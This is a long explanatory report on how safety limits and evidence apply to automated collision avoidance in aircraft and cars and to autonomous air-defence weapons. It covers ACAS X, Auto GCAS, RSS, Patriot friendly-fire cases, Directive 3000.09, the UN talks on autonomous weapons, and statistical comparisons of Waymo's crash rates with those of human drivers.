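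All of this depends on pilots following the advice. In simulations that Katz and colleagues cite, TCAS cut the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft had it, and about 62 if both had it and both crews complied. At Überlingen, one crew did the opposite of what TCAS had advised, and the system's fixed rules handled this unexpected behaviour badly.

Procedures now require pilots to follow the onboard system's advice over the controller's. Once a crew reports doing so, the controller must stop giving that aircraft instructions about separation. Car makers also need to decide in advance which command takes priority when two systems can brake or steer, or when a remote assistant can overrule the car.

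### ACAS X: choosing from a table of costs

TCAS also gave many needless alerts as the skies became busier, and engineers found it hard to fix because its many if-then rules interact. A small change to one rule can affect safety in ways that are difficult to predict. Its successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a table of numerical penalties. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), the American standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the next standard on 20 September 2018.

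The designers of ACAS X began with a probabilistic model of how two aircraft might move in the next minute. The model includes random accelerations by the other aircraft and random delays before the pilot responds. They then assigned penalties. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) describes a large penalty for a near-collision and a small one for giving any advice.

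A computer fills in the table by working backwards from the moment of collision. For each combination of heights, climb rates and remaining time, it calculates the expected penalty for each possible piece of advice, assuming the system makes the best choice at every later step. Suppose, with invented figures, that the penalty is 1,000 for a near-collision and 1 for an alert. If alerting now leaves a 0.1% chance of a near-collision, its expected penalty is 1 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 2. The system should alert if waiting another second would leave a chance of near-collision above 0.2%, and otherwise wait.

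In flight, ACAS X looks up advice in a precomputed table. Its sensors do not give exact positions, so it averages the table's penalties for each option over the positions the aircraft might be in, weighted by likelihood, and chooses the option with the lowest average. Unlike a learned classifier, it works from a table that engineers can inspect and replace.

The optimisation produced some behaviour that a human rule-writer might not have chosen. If two aircraft are flying level at almost the same height, ACAS X may wait before alerting, because it is not yet clear which of them will end up higher. Katz and colleagues also show that a simplified version of the system gives no advice when neither climbing nor descending could prevent the collision. A car should still brake when it cannot avoid hitting a pedestrian, because reducing the impact speed can save the pedestrian's life, whereas a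 mid-air collision is about as deadly whether or not the aircraft manoeuvre. Uber's test car in Tempe followed a rule similar to the simplified system's for unavoidable collisions.

Since 1970, the rate of mid-air collisions among passenger jets has fallen nearly a hundredfold, to about one in 650 million flight hours. TCAS contributed to this fall, but so did better air traffic control and training. ACAS X is too new to account for most of it.

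Limits meant to stop a collision avoidance system from causing harm can also stop it from preventing a collision. TCAS stops advising manoeuvres below certain heights because an instruction to descend near the ground could cause a crash, and because many aircraft fly close together around airports. On 29 January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The airliner's TCAS announced nearby traffic about 20 seconds before the collision, but according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the altitude limits kept it from telling the crew how to avoid the helicopter.

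The NTSB found that a newer system using position reports broadcast by other aircraft could have given the first alert 59 seconds before the collision. Its *Aviation Investigation Report AIR-26-02* recommends requiring ACAS X on new aircraft and studying whether the height limits could be lower. The NTSB wants lower limits only if tests show they are safe, which is sensible because each extra alert close to the ground risks a needless manoeuvre there.

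### Fighter jets that pull up by themselves

TCAS and the airliner version of ACAS X advise pilots, while the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes the controls. It predicts the jet's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the jet is about to hit the ground and the pilot does nothing, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls into a steep climb and then returns control to the pilot.

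Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn. His F-16 fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet, and he was less than four seconds from death when the jet's collision avoidance system pulled it out of the dive. The article lists the designers' three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions.

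Preventing collisions comes last among Auto GCAS's design priorities, although it is the system's purpose. Fighter pilots deliberately fly low, dive at targets and fly close to other jets. A system that took the controls whenever the ground was near would make those missions impossible and could cause crashes. According to Defence Blog, pilots can override Auto GCAS. They would probably do so routinely if it kept interrupting them. The designers therefore made it wait until almost the last moment, when a conscious pilot would already have pulled up.

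Before the Air Force adopted it, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, by the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, reports 13. The laboratory, which helped develop the system, says it can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies a working jet into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

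This success transfers only partly to cars. The ground stays where the map shows it, so a jet can wait until the last moment with little added risk. Pedestrians can change direction, and Pan and colleagues' monitor, which also waits, missed many pedestrian-sized objects that crossed suddenly. The priorities transfer better, because an automatic brake can't protect anyone if drivers switch it off.

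### Perception errors and the proof

All the proofs for cars depend on the software's estimate of where things are. If the car does not detect a pedestrian, RSS requires no response to her, and the barrier function measures the distance to something else. In Tempe, a monitor that relied on the software's wrong prediction of the woman's path would have found nothing to correct.

Engineers can allow for measurement errors of limited size by increasing the required distance. In the 79-metre example, suppose the car's sensors could overstate the gap by up to 2 metres and the front car's speed by up to 1 m/s. Recalculating with the worst-case values adds just under 6 metres to the required distance, and the proof holds again. Adding distance does not help if the car misses an object completely.

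To reduce the risk of missed objects, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent subsystems that can each detect any object. They aim for no more than one fatality per billion hours of driving. If two subsystems each made a dangerous error once in about 32,000 hours, and the errors were independent, both would make one in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Testing each subsystem for 32,000 hours is much easier than testing a car for a billion.

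As with a second check on a target, this works only if the two subsystems' errors are independent. If fog or low sun made 1% of one subsystem's errors coincide with errors in the other, both would fail together about once in 3.2 million hours, more than 300 times as often as if their errors were independent. Independence is more plausible for a monitor with its own lidar, such as the one Pan and colleagues describe, than for one that relies on the planner's list of objects.

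### Blocked traffic and cut-ins

A gap of 79 metres at 67 mph is about 2.6 seconds, longer than many drivers leave. If every car kept that gap, a lane would carry about 1,300 cars an hour, well below what a busy freeway lane carries. With a 39-metre gap, it would carry about 2,450.

Other drivers would also move into the gap. If one of them merges 30 metres ahead at the same speed, the automated car has to drop back another 49 metres to restore the gap, which takes about 25 seconds if it drives 2 m/s slower than the traffic. Someone else may merge before it has finished.

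Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that very strict assumptions make a car useless in traffic. Assuming that any car in front might stop dead would be safer, but the required distances would be too long for traffic to flow. They say regulators should set reasonable values for these assumptions, which can differ between human drivers and machines and between dry roads and ice. Under RSS, a reckless cut-in is also the merging driver's fault. The car behind need not brake as hard as possible to restore the gap, but it must return to a safe distance if it can do so without endangering anyone else.

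Less cautious values can also increase the risk to the driver behind. The automated car's following distance falls from 79 to 39 metres only because it must brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4. When it does, the driver behind has to brake harder too, and may be a person who reacts more slowly and has left a shorter gap. Under RSS, that driver would be at fault for the resulting collision, but the automated car's shorter following distance would have helped to cause it.

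### Blameless cars that still hit people

RSS offers a guarantee that a car will not cause a collision, but not that it will never be in one. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) makes the same distinction and explains that, under RSS, responsibility for a crash falls on whoever failed to respond properly. A company could find that convenient, since its cars could injure people and still comply with every rule.

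Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues answer that the stronger promise is impossible, because a car in the middle lane of a full motorway cannot prevent the cars around it from hitting it. It could avoid that position only by staying parked. They still require the car to brake or steer away from a collision that another driver's rule-breaking would cause, even though the car would not be to blame, as long as it can do so without breaking its own duties to everyone else. That limit would have ruled out the abrupt swerves that led to Avride's recall, because they took the car towards a vehicle in the next lane.

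Whether a car is blameless still depends on the developer's assumptions. In the earlier example, a developer who assumes that no child will step out less than 8 metres ahead can let the car drive at 21 mph. If a child steps out at 5 metres, the car hits her at about 14 mph without breaking the developer's rule. A developer who assumed 5 metres would have limited the car to 16 mph, and it would have stopped in time. The mathematics is correct in both cases, so regulators who want to protect the child have to examine the assumption and count injuries even when the car was not at fault.

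## What limits can be placed on a defensive weapon?

Before an attack, commanders can decide what a defensive weapon may fire at, where and when. They can also give its crew better ways to recognise friendly aircraft and to call off a shot. All these limits fail when the information they depend on is wrong or does not reach the crew.

### Targets, zones and periods

After the loss of the Tornado, a Royal Air Force board of inquiry concluded that Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile should have matched the threats known to be in Iraq rather than threats worldwide, according to McCarthy's 2013 MIT master's thesis on the accident, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*.

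Suppose the worldwide criteria match one friendly flight in 5,000 and the narrower ones match one in 50,000 (both rates are invented). Over the war's 41,000 coalition flights, the worldwide criteria would give about 8 false targets and the narrower ones 0.8. If missing a missile is ten times as bad as firing at a false target, narrowing the criteria is worthwhile unless it makes the battery miss more than about 0.7 missiles. Iraq's air force stayed on the ground, so the expected number of such misses was probably close to zero. Narrow criteria fail, however, when the enemy has a weapon that planners did not expect.

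Commanders can also allow automatic fire at missiles but require approval to fire at aircraft, which usually leave more time to decide. This protects an aircraft only if the software labels it correctly, and Patriot labelled the Tornado a missile. It would be safer to allow automatic fire only at ballistic missiles, which fall faster than any jet flies. Even that limit would not have saved the F/A-18 in April 2003, because the false track appeared to be a ballistic missile.

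Allowing weapons to fire automatically only within a set zone gives the crew time to assess a target before it enters the zone. Suppose a ship detects a cruise missile 20 km away, approaching at 250 m/s, and its weapons may fire automatically only within 5 km. The crew has 60 seconds to decide whether to fire, and the weapons then have 20 seconds to stop the missile. If the missile is three times as fast, the crew has 20 seconds and the weapons have less than 7. The limit does not protect friendly aircraft inside the zone, such as jets landing on a nearby carrier.

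Crews can also limit automatic fire to times when an attack is likely. But a raid can provoke retaliation while friendly aircraft are still returning from it, as happened in the Red Sea on the night of the Gettysburg shooting. In that case, the crew has the most reason to use automatic fire while many friendly jets are in the air.

### Corridors home

The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors, which are strips of airspace where friendly aircraft fly at agreed heights and speeds. Batteries hold fire there unless they have strong evidence of an attack. A corridor can protect an aircraft whose IFF has failed, because the battery's radar shows where it is flying.

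The Tornado's crew followed the speed and height procedures for approaching their base. They stayed high until late and then descended steeply, which made the jet's path resemble a missile's. The board of inquiry thought the planners might have chosen a different route if they had considered where the Patriot batteries were and how missiles were likely to approach. A safe corridor therefore has to keep aircraft off flight paths that the batteries' software classifies as hostile.

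A damaged jet may be unable to stay in its corridor, and an enemy who learns where the corridor is can send a missile along it. Changing the corridor frequently makes it harder to exploit, but increases the chance that some battery will have an old version.

### Stronger IFF, and a warning when it fails

McCarthy argues that loading the Mode 1 codes would have given the Patriot battery a second check on the Tornado. That check might not have helped, because the board thought a power failure was the most likely reason the jet did not respond, and a power failure could have disabled both modes. Using two modes protects against a missing code much better than against a failed transponder.

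Ground crew had tested only Mode 4 before take-off. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft did not report a fault, and the inquiry did not establish why. The head of the RAF's Strike Command later recommended testing every aircraft's reply after take-off. McCarthy proposes repeating the test whenever a new controller takes over the aircraft. He also wants an independent source to check the codes, because a ground crew that tests a transponder against the codes it has just loaded will not notice if those codes are wrong.

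The Tornado's cockpit had no warning for certain power failures. The RAF had procedures for flying without IFF, but a crew could use them only if they knew their IFF had failed, and the board also found the instructions misleading. Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every type of failure. The Gettysburg's crew needed a warning that their own equipment was not showing friendly replies. With that warning, a crew would know that a missing reply is little evidence that an aircraft is hostile, but they would still have to identify the aircraft.

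Improving IFF reduces the number of friendly aircraft that don't reply to it, but can put the remaining ones in more danger, because a crew that trusts IFF may be quicker to fire at the rare friendly jet whose transponder has failed.

### A shared air picture

Air-defence units can share their tracks, so that a battery has information about an aircraft from other radars and controllers. On 4 May 2026, the US State Department announced it had approved the sale to Kuwait of the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), which links air-defence equipment into one network. Binnie reports that Kuwait asked for eight command centres, 14 kits for fire units, 35 for launchers and 24 IFF encryptors, for an estimated $2.5 billion. The department cited an emergency to waive the usual review by Congress. Kuwait will use the network with new Patriot radars that cover all directions. The United States approved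 the sale of up to eight of them in March, for an estimated $8 billion.

Nobody has shown that this equipment would have saved the three American F-15Es lost over Kuwait on 2 March. If a Kuwaiti fighter pilot shot them down, as press reports say, giving people on the ground a better picture of the airspace would have helped only if that information had reached the pilot in time. The approval does not mean that the network is in use, and crews will have to learn how to operate it.

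A shared picture can also spread mistakes. If one unit labels an airliner as a missile and the network copies that label to every screen, other crews may take it as confirmation. Each track should therefore show where its label came from. Crews also need rules for when the network fails, as Link 16 did on the evening before the Gettysburg fired.

### Hold fire and abort

A hold-fire order prevents further launches, and an abort command stops an interceptor already in flight. Both can limit a mistake that someone notices late, but there may be very little time to use them. Suppose an interceptor takes 20 seconds to reach its target. If someone needs 12 seconds to recognise the aircraft as friendly and 5 to pass the message to the right console, that leaves 3 seconds to abort. If the message has to go through another command post that adds 5 seconds, it arrives 2 seconds too late.

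Letting any crew member halt firing would save time, but someone might then stop a shot at a real missile. The halt control should have only one purpose, unlike Patriot's standby setting.

### The missing limits above the Tornado's crew

McCarthy analysed which limits were missing on the night the Tornado was lost and who should have imposed them. He used STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a method developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, who supervised his thesis. STAMP treats safety as a problem of control, so the analyst looks for the constraints that people or machines should have enforced at each level of the system. Traditional accident analysis instead traces a chain of events back to a broken part or an operator's mistake.

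The basic unit of this analysis is a control loop. A controller, which can be a person, a program or a headquarters, has a safety constraint to enforce and a way to give commands. It uses feedback to maintain a model of what is happening. Accidents often occur when that model no longer matches reality.

On the night of the shooting, the battery crew believed a missile was coming towards them, and the Tornado's crew believed their IFF was working. The air wing believed the pilots would hear about any fault in flight, and the headquarters in Qatar believed checks on the ground were enough. None of them had feedback that would have corrected these beliefs in time.

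McCarthy found a gap at every level of command:

| Level | What was missing | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado crew | Any sign that their IFF had failed | A cockpit warning for every type of failure |
| RAF air wing | Tests of all IFF modes before take-off, and of replies in flight | Independent tests before take-off and at each handover |
| Patriot battery | A second way to identify aircraft | Stricter conditions for operating without a data link |
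| Patriot battalion | An instruction to narrow the missile criteria, and training in identifying targets | Instructions by another route if the data link is down, and better training |
| Land command | A warning to batteries that friendly aircraft were close | A fuller air picture for batteries |
| Air command | Approach procedures that allowed for the Patriot batteries | New approach routes and safe corridors |
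| Combined headquarters | Adequate policies on IFF, airspace and missile criteria | Common rules for all forces in the area |

The battalion could have told the battery by radio relay to narrow its criteria, and the crew could have entered the new criteria by hand. McCarthy thinks the relay was too slow for the crew to ask about an unidentified aircraft during the engagement. So the battalion needed to send that instruction beforehand.

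Commanders had knowingly allowed the battery to operate without a data link because nearby troops needed protection from missiles. McCarthy accepts that friendly aircraft must sometimes fly within range of such a battery. He recommends minimum conditions for operating one without outside information, such as having every IFF mode working.

The analysis is useful because it shows what commanders could have changed before the crew had only a minute to decide. But an investigator who looks for a missing constraint at every level will probably find one, and the method does not show how much each missing constraint contributed. McCarthy also relied on published findings, so he could not always explain why a headquarters had acted as it did.

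### The missile that nobody shot down

A strict identification rule can also let a real threat through. On 20 November 2026, during a large Russian attack on Ukraine, a Swedish Gripen pilot under NATO command tried to intercept a suspected Russian cruise missile over Poland. The pilot had permission to shoot once the object met the identification requirements, but in severe weather could not identify it by eye or with the jet's electro-optical sensors, and so did not fire. The Kyiv Independent's *Swedish Gripen pilot unable to shoot down suspected Russian missile over Poland* attributes this account to a senior Polish commander.

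Poland's defence minister said that two Russian missiles and a suspected jet-powered drone fell on Polish territory during the attack. No injuries were reported, but a missile that is not intercepted could hit a house.

The rule may still have been reasonable in peacetime. Suppose that shooting down an airliner by mistake would kill 150 people and that letting a missile through would kill one person on average, because most of the land along its path is empty. By the formula used earlier, the pilot should fire only if the chance that the object is a missile exceeds

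150 / (150 + 1) ≈ 99.3%

If the missile were heading for a city and would kill 50 people on average, the threshold would fall to 75%. A rule that always requires visual identification treats both cases alike. Polish forces were also receiving tracking data from Ukraine, and a more flexible rule might let commanders rely on such data when an object threatens a city.

### What US policy requires

The current version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, took effect on 25 January 2023. A White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update and requires a review every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The memorandum's 90-day deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

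The directive requires weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it sets no minimum time for a decision. A commander can exercise that judgment beforehand by choosing the targets, area and period for automatic fire. If the weapon cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area, it must stop or seek further input from an operator. The directive does not ban any particular weapon, as a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense when the new version came out.

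Senior officials must review autonomous weapons before development and deployment unless the weapons qualify for an exemption, according to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*. One exemption covers the local defence of occupied bases and crewed vehicles or ships against time-critical or saturation attacks, in which threats arrive too fast or in numbers too large for people to approve each shot. To qualify, the weapon must have an operator supervising it and may select only objects as targets, not people. Phalanx on a warship fits this description.

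The exemption removes only the senior review. Commanders and operators must still follow the law of war, weapon safety rules and rules of engagement (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

The 2023 version added an exemption for weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles. A miss by one of these weapons usually means losing equipment, while a false alarm could kill the crew of a friendly aircraft. The threshold formula therefore implies that a weapon guarding an uncrewed vehicle should need much stronger evidence before firing at anything that may have people on board.

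Under the Pentagon's recent counter-drone memo, legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days, and anyone who denies a request to use a counter-drone system must record why, according to the official release in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*. The armed services will not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. The Pentagon has since reissued the memo, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

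Avoiding duplicate reviews makes sense, but a change in a weapon's surroundings can matter as much as a change in its software. For example, reviewers who checked only Patriot's equipment could have overlooked the thousands of friendly flights around it in 2003.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to defensive fire too. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, defines attacks as violence against an adversary "whether in offence or in defence". Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists the law's main duties: to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid disproportionate civilian harm and to take feasible precautions.

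The rule of distinction prohibits a battery from directing fire at a civilian airliner. Proportionality matters when a crew intercepts a missile over a town, because falling wreckage may kill civilians. The commander must judge whether the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage of stopping the missile.

Legal precautions include checking the target and cancelling the attack if it turns out to be civilian, so a working abort command can help a crew obey the law. Which precautions are feasible depends on the time available. A crew with ten seconds can do little checking, but the people who plan the defence may have weeks to distribute airline routes and test the equipment.

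These three rules mainly protect civilians. They offer little protection to a friendly fighter jet, so the limits that prevent fratricide come mostly from military orders and procedures.

### The Red Cross proposal and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Its proposed restrictions, published in 2021, would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and scale of use, and the situations in which a weapon may operate. They would also require that a human be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time. In The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*, ICRC official Cordula Droege says the aim is not to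 ban all autonomous weapons.

A supervised battery that fires only at incoming missiles over a small area could probably comply. Leaving it in automatic mode for weeks beneath a busy air route would be much harder to justify.

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and makes decisions by consensus. In September 2026, its expert group agreed on elements of a possible instrument. The group's chair explains in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, that these elements cover human judgment and control, risk reduction, and accountability.

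GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Patriot in automatic mode would seem to fit that description, although the group later changed the text.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the United States, Russia and others weakened the final text. The text no longer mentions predictability, reliability or traceability, and it omits design and development. Those omissions matter for air defence because designers decide whether a crew will get a warning when IFF fails. The chair says the text still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects. In a statement recorded by the United Nations, Turkey says the text creates no new legal standard and does not require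 constant direct human control.

The convention's review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. About 100 countries had supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity.

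The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement, the Associated Press notes in *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, published by WFTV. Some observers want negotiations held elsewhere. That might produce stronger rules sooner, but they might not bind the countries that make many of these weapons.

### Should defence be an exception?

Opponents of tighter limits fear that defenders will die while waiting for permission to fire or for a target to be identified. They can point to USS Stark, whose Phalanx gun was on standby when missiles hit the ship. Russia told the UN meeting in September that existing law is sufficient, that autonomous weapons can reduce harm, and that each state should decide how humans control them.

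Some people who want stricter rules also accept an exception for defensive weapons. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a law that would give people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, but it would exclude time-critical defensive systems and let commanders obtain waivers. A missile travelling at 300 m/s covers 1.5 km in five seconds, roughly the effective range of the Phalanx gun. Without the exclusion, the gun might have no time left to fire.

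But defensive exceptions can widen. The 2023 directive, for example, extended its exemption to weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. Drones also make it easier to argue that a base is always under threat of a time-critical attack. Just Security warns that people often confuse the categories of autonomous weapon, which can lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy them. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the whole chain from sensor to strike. This could matter for a network such as IBCS, in which one unit may fire at a target tracked by another unit's radar.

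Limits can also help keep a defence working. Paul Scharre, who studies military technology, argues in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that armed forces need rules so that their weapons work as intended. He considers the loss of trust in Patriot after the 2003 friendly-fire shootings more damaging than the shootings, because it sidelined the system. By this reasoning, a limit that delays some shots may still save defenders if it prevents a mistake that would take the system out of use.

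An exception is easier to justify when it depends on the situation, not just the type of weapon. Automatic fire from a supervised Phalanx is necessary when missiles are closing on a crewed ship, but usually not in a quiet port with airliners overhead. However, someone has to recognise when the situation has changed. If the crew does not expect an attack, as on the Stark, a gun kept on standby until someone declares an emergency may never fire.

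## How can anyone show that such a system is safe enough?

Counting crashes is the most direct way to judge an automated car's safety, but fatal crashes are so rare that a fleet has to drive hundreds of millions of miles before the count is reliable. Developers therefore also use data on less serious crashes, simulated tests and written safety arguments. Armed forces have far fewer real engagements to count, and they keep most of their test results secret.

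### Three divided by the death rate

Suppose a fleet's true death rate is r per mile. The chance that it drives m miles without a death is about e^(−rm), which falls to 5% when rm is about 3. So

miles needed with no deaths ≈ 3 / r

A fleet that drives this far without a death has shown, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is below r. If the rate were r or higher, the chance of driving that far without a death would be at most 5%.

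NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the US rate for 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives

3 / 0.000000011 ≈ 273 million miles

The best-known version of this calculation is in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research institute RAND. It used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives a requirement of 275 million miles. As human drivers get safer, showing that a machine is no worse takes more miles. The US rate for the first half of 2026 was 1.02, according to FOX 9's *Minnesota traffic deaths rise in first half of 2026* (2026), which would raise the requirement to 294 million miles.

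Each death also raises the requirement, whoever caused it:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.10 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 270 million |
| 1 | About 430 million |
| 2 | About 570 million |
| 3 | About 700 million |

Showing a modest improvement takes far more driving. Suppose a fleet's true death rate is 20% below the human rate. Over a distance in which human drivers would cause n deaths, the fleet would cause 0.8n on average, with a typical random variation of √(0.8n). To be statistically significant at 95% confidence, the difference of 0.2n must exceed about 1.645 × √(0.8n), so n must be at least 54. Human drivers would cause that many deaths in 4.9 billion miles, a distance that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 225 years to cover. Even then, the fleet would have only a 50% chance of showing a significant improvement.

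Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not prove a car safe before its release. Paddock told GlobalSpec that no developer at the time had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. By June 2026, Waymo reported 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It drove most of them as a taxi service, so the public shared the road with the cars while the evidence built up.

Waymo's total has almost reached the 273 million miles, but the simple rule no longer applies because people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and someone in another vehicle died. The national rate is also a poor comparison for a city taxi service because it includes rural roads and freeways.

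*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, offers a closer match by comparing Waymo's driverless vehicles with human-driven ones on surface streets in the same urban areas. Human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with no fatal crashes, while human drivers would be expected to have had about 1.1 over that distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 33% chance of driving that far with no fatal crashes.

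### Waymo against the average driver

Crashes that injure someone are much more common than fatal crashes, so their rates can be meaningfully compared sooner. The newest peer-reviewed comparison appears to be *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver and sorts crashes into eleven types. Human Progress lists the main reductions in crashes with a reported injury: 96% at intersections, 93% for single-vehicle crashes, 92% for pedestrians, 82% for cyclists and for motorcyclists, and 74% for side impacts.

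Waymo has since applied the same method to 271.3 million miles, including the earlier miles, but the new figures have not been peer reviewed. The intervals below account only for chance variation in Waymo's own counts and treat the human figures as exact.

| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% (94–98%) |
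| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% (36–58%) |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (84–97%) |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% (90–100%) |
| Sideways contact | 68 | 12 | 82% (69–91%) |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% (74–94%) |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% (63–92%) |

Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. Its figures imply 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Because there were so few crashes, the interval for the reduction is wide, from about 85% to 99%.

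Front-to-rear crashes fell the least, probably because another driver usually causes them by running into the Waymo. They matter here because a car that often braked for no reason should be hit from behind more often than one driven by a human. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymos 40% less often, though this is based on 13 crashes and the confidence interval just includes no difference. Waymos ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often, based on only two crashes.

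Waymo's researchers calculate the expected human figures from police-reported crashes and official mileage in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most, and they raise the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates people never report.

Both sides of the comparison must also count the same thing. Police recorded about 5.9 million US crashes in 2022, but these involved about 10.5 million vehicles. A taxi fleet counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so comparing its count with the number of human crashes would make an equally safe fleet look nearly twice as dangerous.

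### Do the comparisons hold up?

Weighting by location makes a large difference in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues calculate 1.27 for human drivers. The allowance for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the gap. IIHS used the whole urban area, which probably includes many streets that are safer than the dense districts where Waymo mostly drove, so its benchmark may understate the human crash rate in those districts. Waymo's injury-crash rate in the city is 76% lower than the human rate using the IIHS benchmark, compared with 90% lower on Waymo's own figures. For all crashes serious enough to report to police, IIHS found only a 35% reduction in San Francisco. That estimate is based on 25 Waymo crashes, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 58%.

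Neither study could compare Waymo with human drivers at the same times of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour. This may make Waymo look less safe than it is, since crash rates are higher late at night and 41% of its crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. The results also don't extend to roads outside the comparison. Analysts have objected that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The human benchmark also excludes the freeway construction zones that led to Waymo's June 2026 recall.

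Waymo's employees wrote the peer-reviewed paper, and the company has an interest in the result. But federal rules require it to report these crashes, and it publishes the data behind each figure so that others can repeat the analysis. Teoh and colleagues did a separate analysis, in which they read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo's overall rate of crashes that met this test was 68% below the human rate (interval 60% to 75%), and its injury-crash rate was 81% lower. The two studies' agreement on injuries is reassuring because their methods differ so much, though IIHS still had to use Waymo's own mileage. No other operator publishes enough mileage data for the same comparison.

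Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compares the share of crashes of each type, which doesn't require mileage. Across all operators, driverless cars had a smaller share of single-vehicle crashes and of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path. This fits the Waymo results but cannot show how often the cars crash. Jang also shows that the federal data can mislead. Only the automated car needed a tow in 791 crashes, while the other party needed one in 159. Operators tow a car that can no longer drive itself even if the damage is slight, so treating every tow as a sign of a serious crash would make the automated cars look worse.

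Without the allowance for unreported injuries, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. There were also fewer people to hurt, because nearly half of the Waymos in the IIHS study's more serious crashes had nobody inside. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference in how often a crash injures someone.

When Waymo compares its crash rate with that of human drivers, it counts only crashes in which something touches its vehicle, to match the police data on human drivers. The comparison would therefore leave out a motorcyclist who falls while avoiding a Waymo that braked for no reason. It also leaves out such crashes when human drivers cause them, but a machine might cause them more or less often than people do.

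Waymo also keeps changing the software, so its total combines the records of many versions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the fleet had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025. The fleet has since added about 17 million a month. Over the distance a new version would drive in one month, human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes, and Waymo at its usual rate would have 11. A month is therefore enough to notice if a new version were as bad as the average driver at avoiding injuries. But human drivers would cause far less than one death on average over that distance, so a month of driving gives almost no evidence about whether a new version is more likely to kill someone.

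### A driver who never looks away

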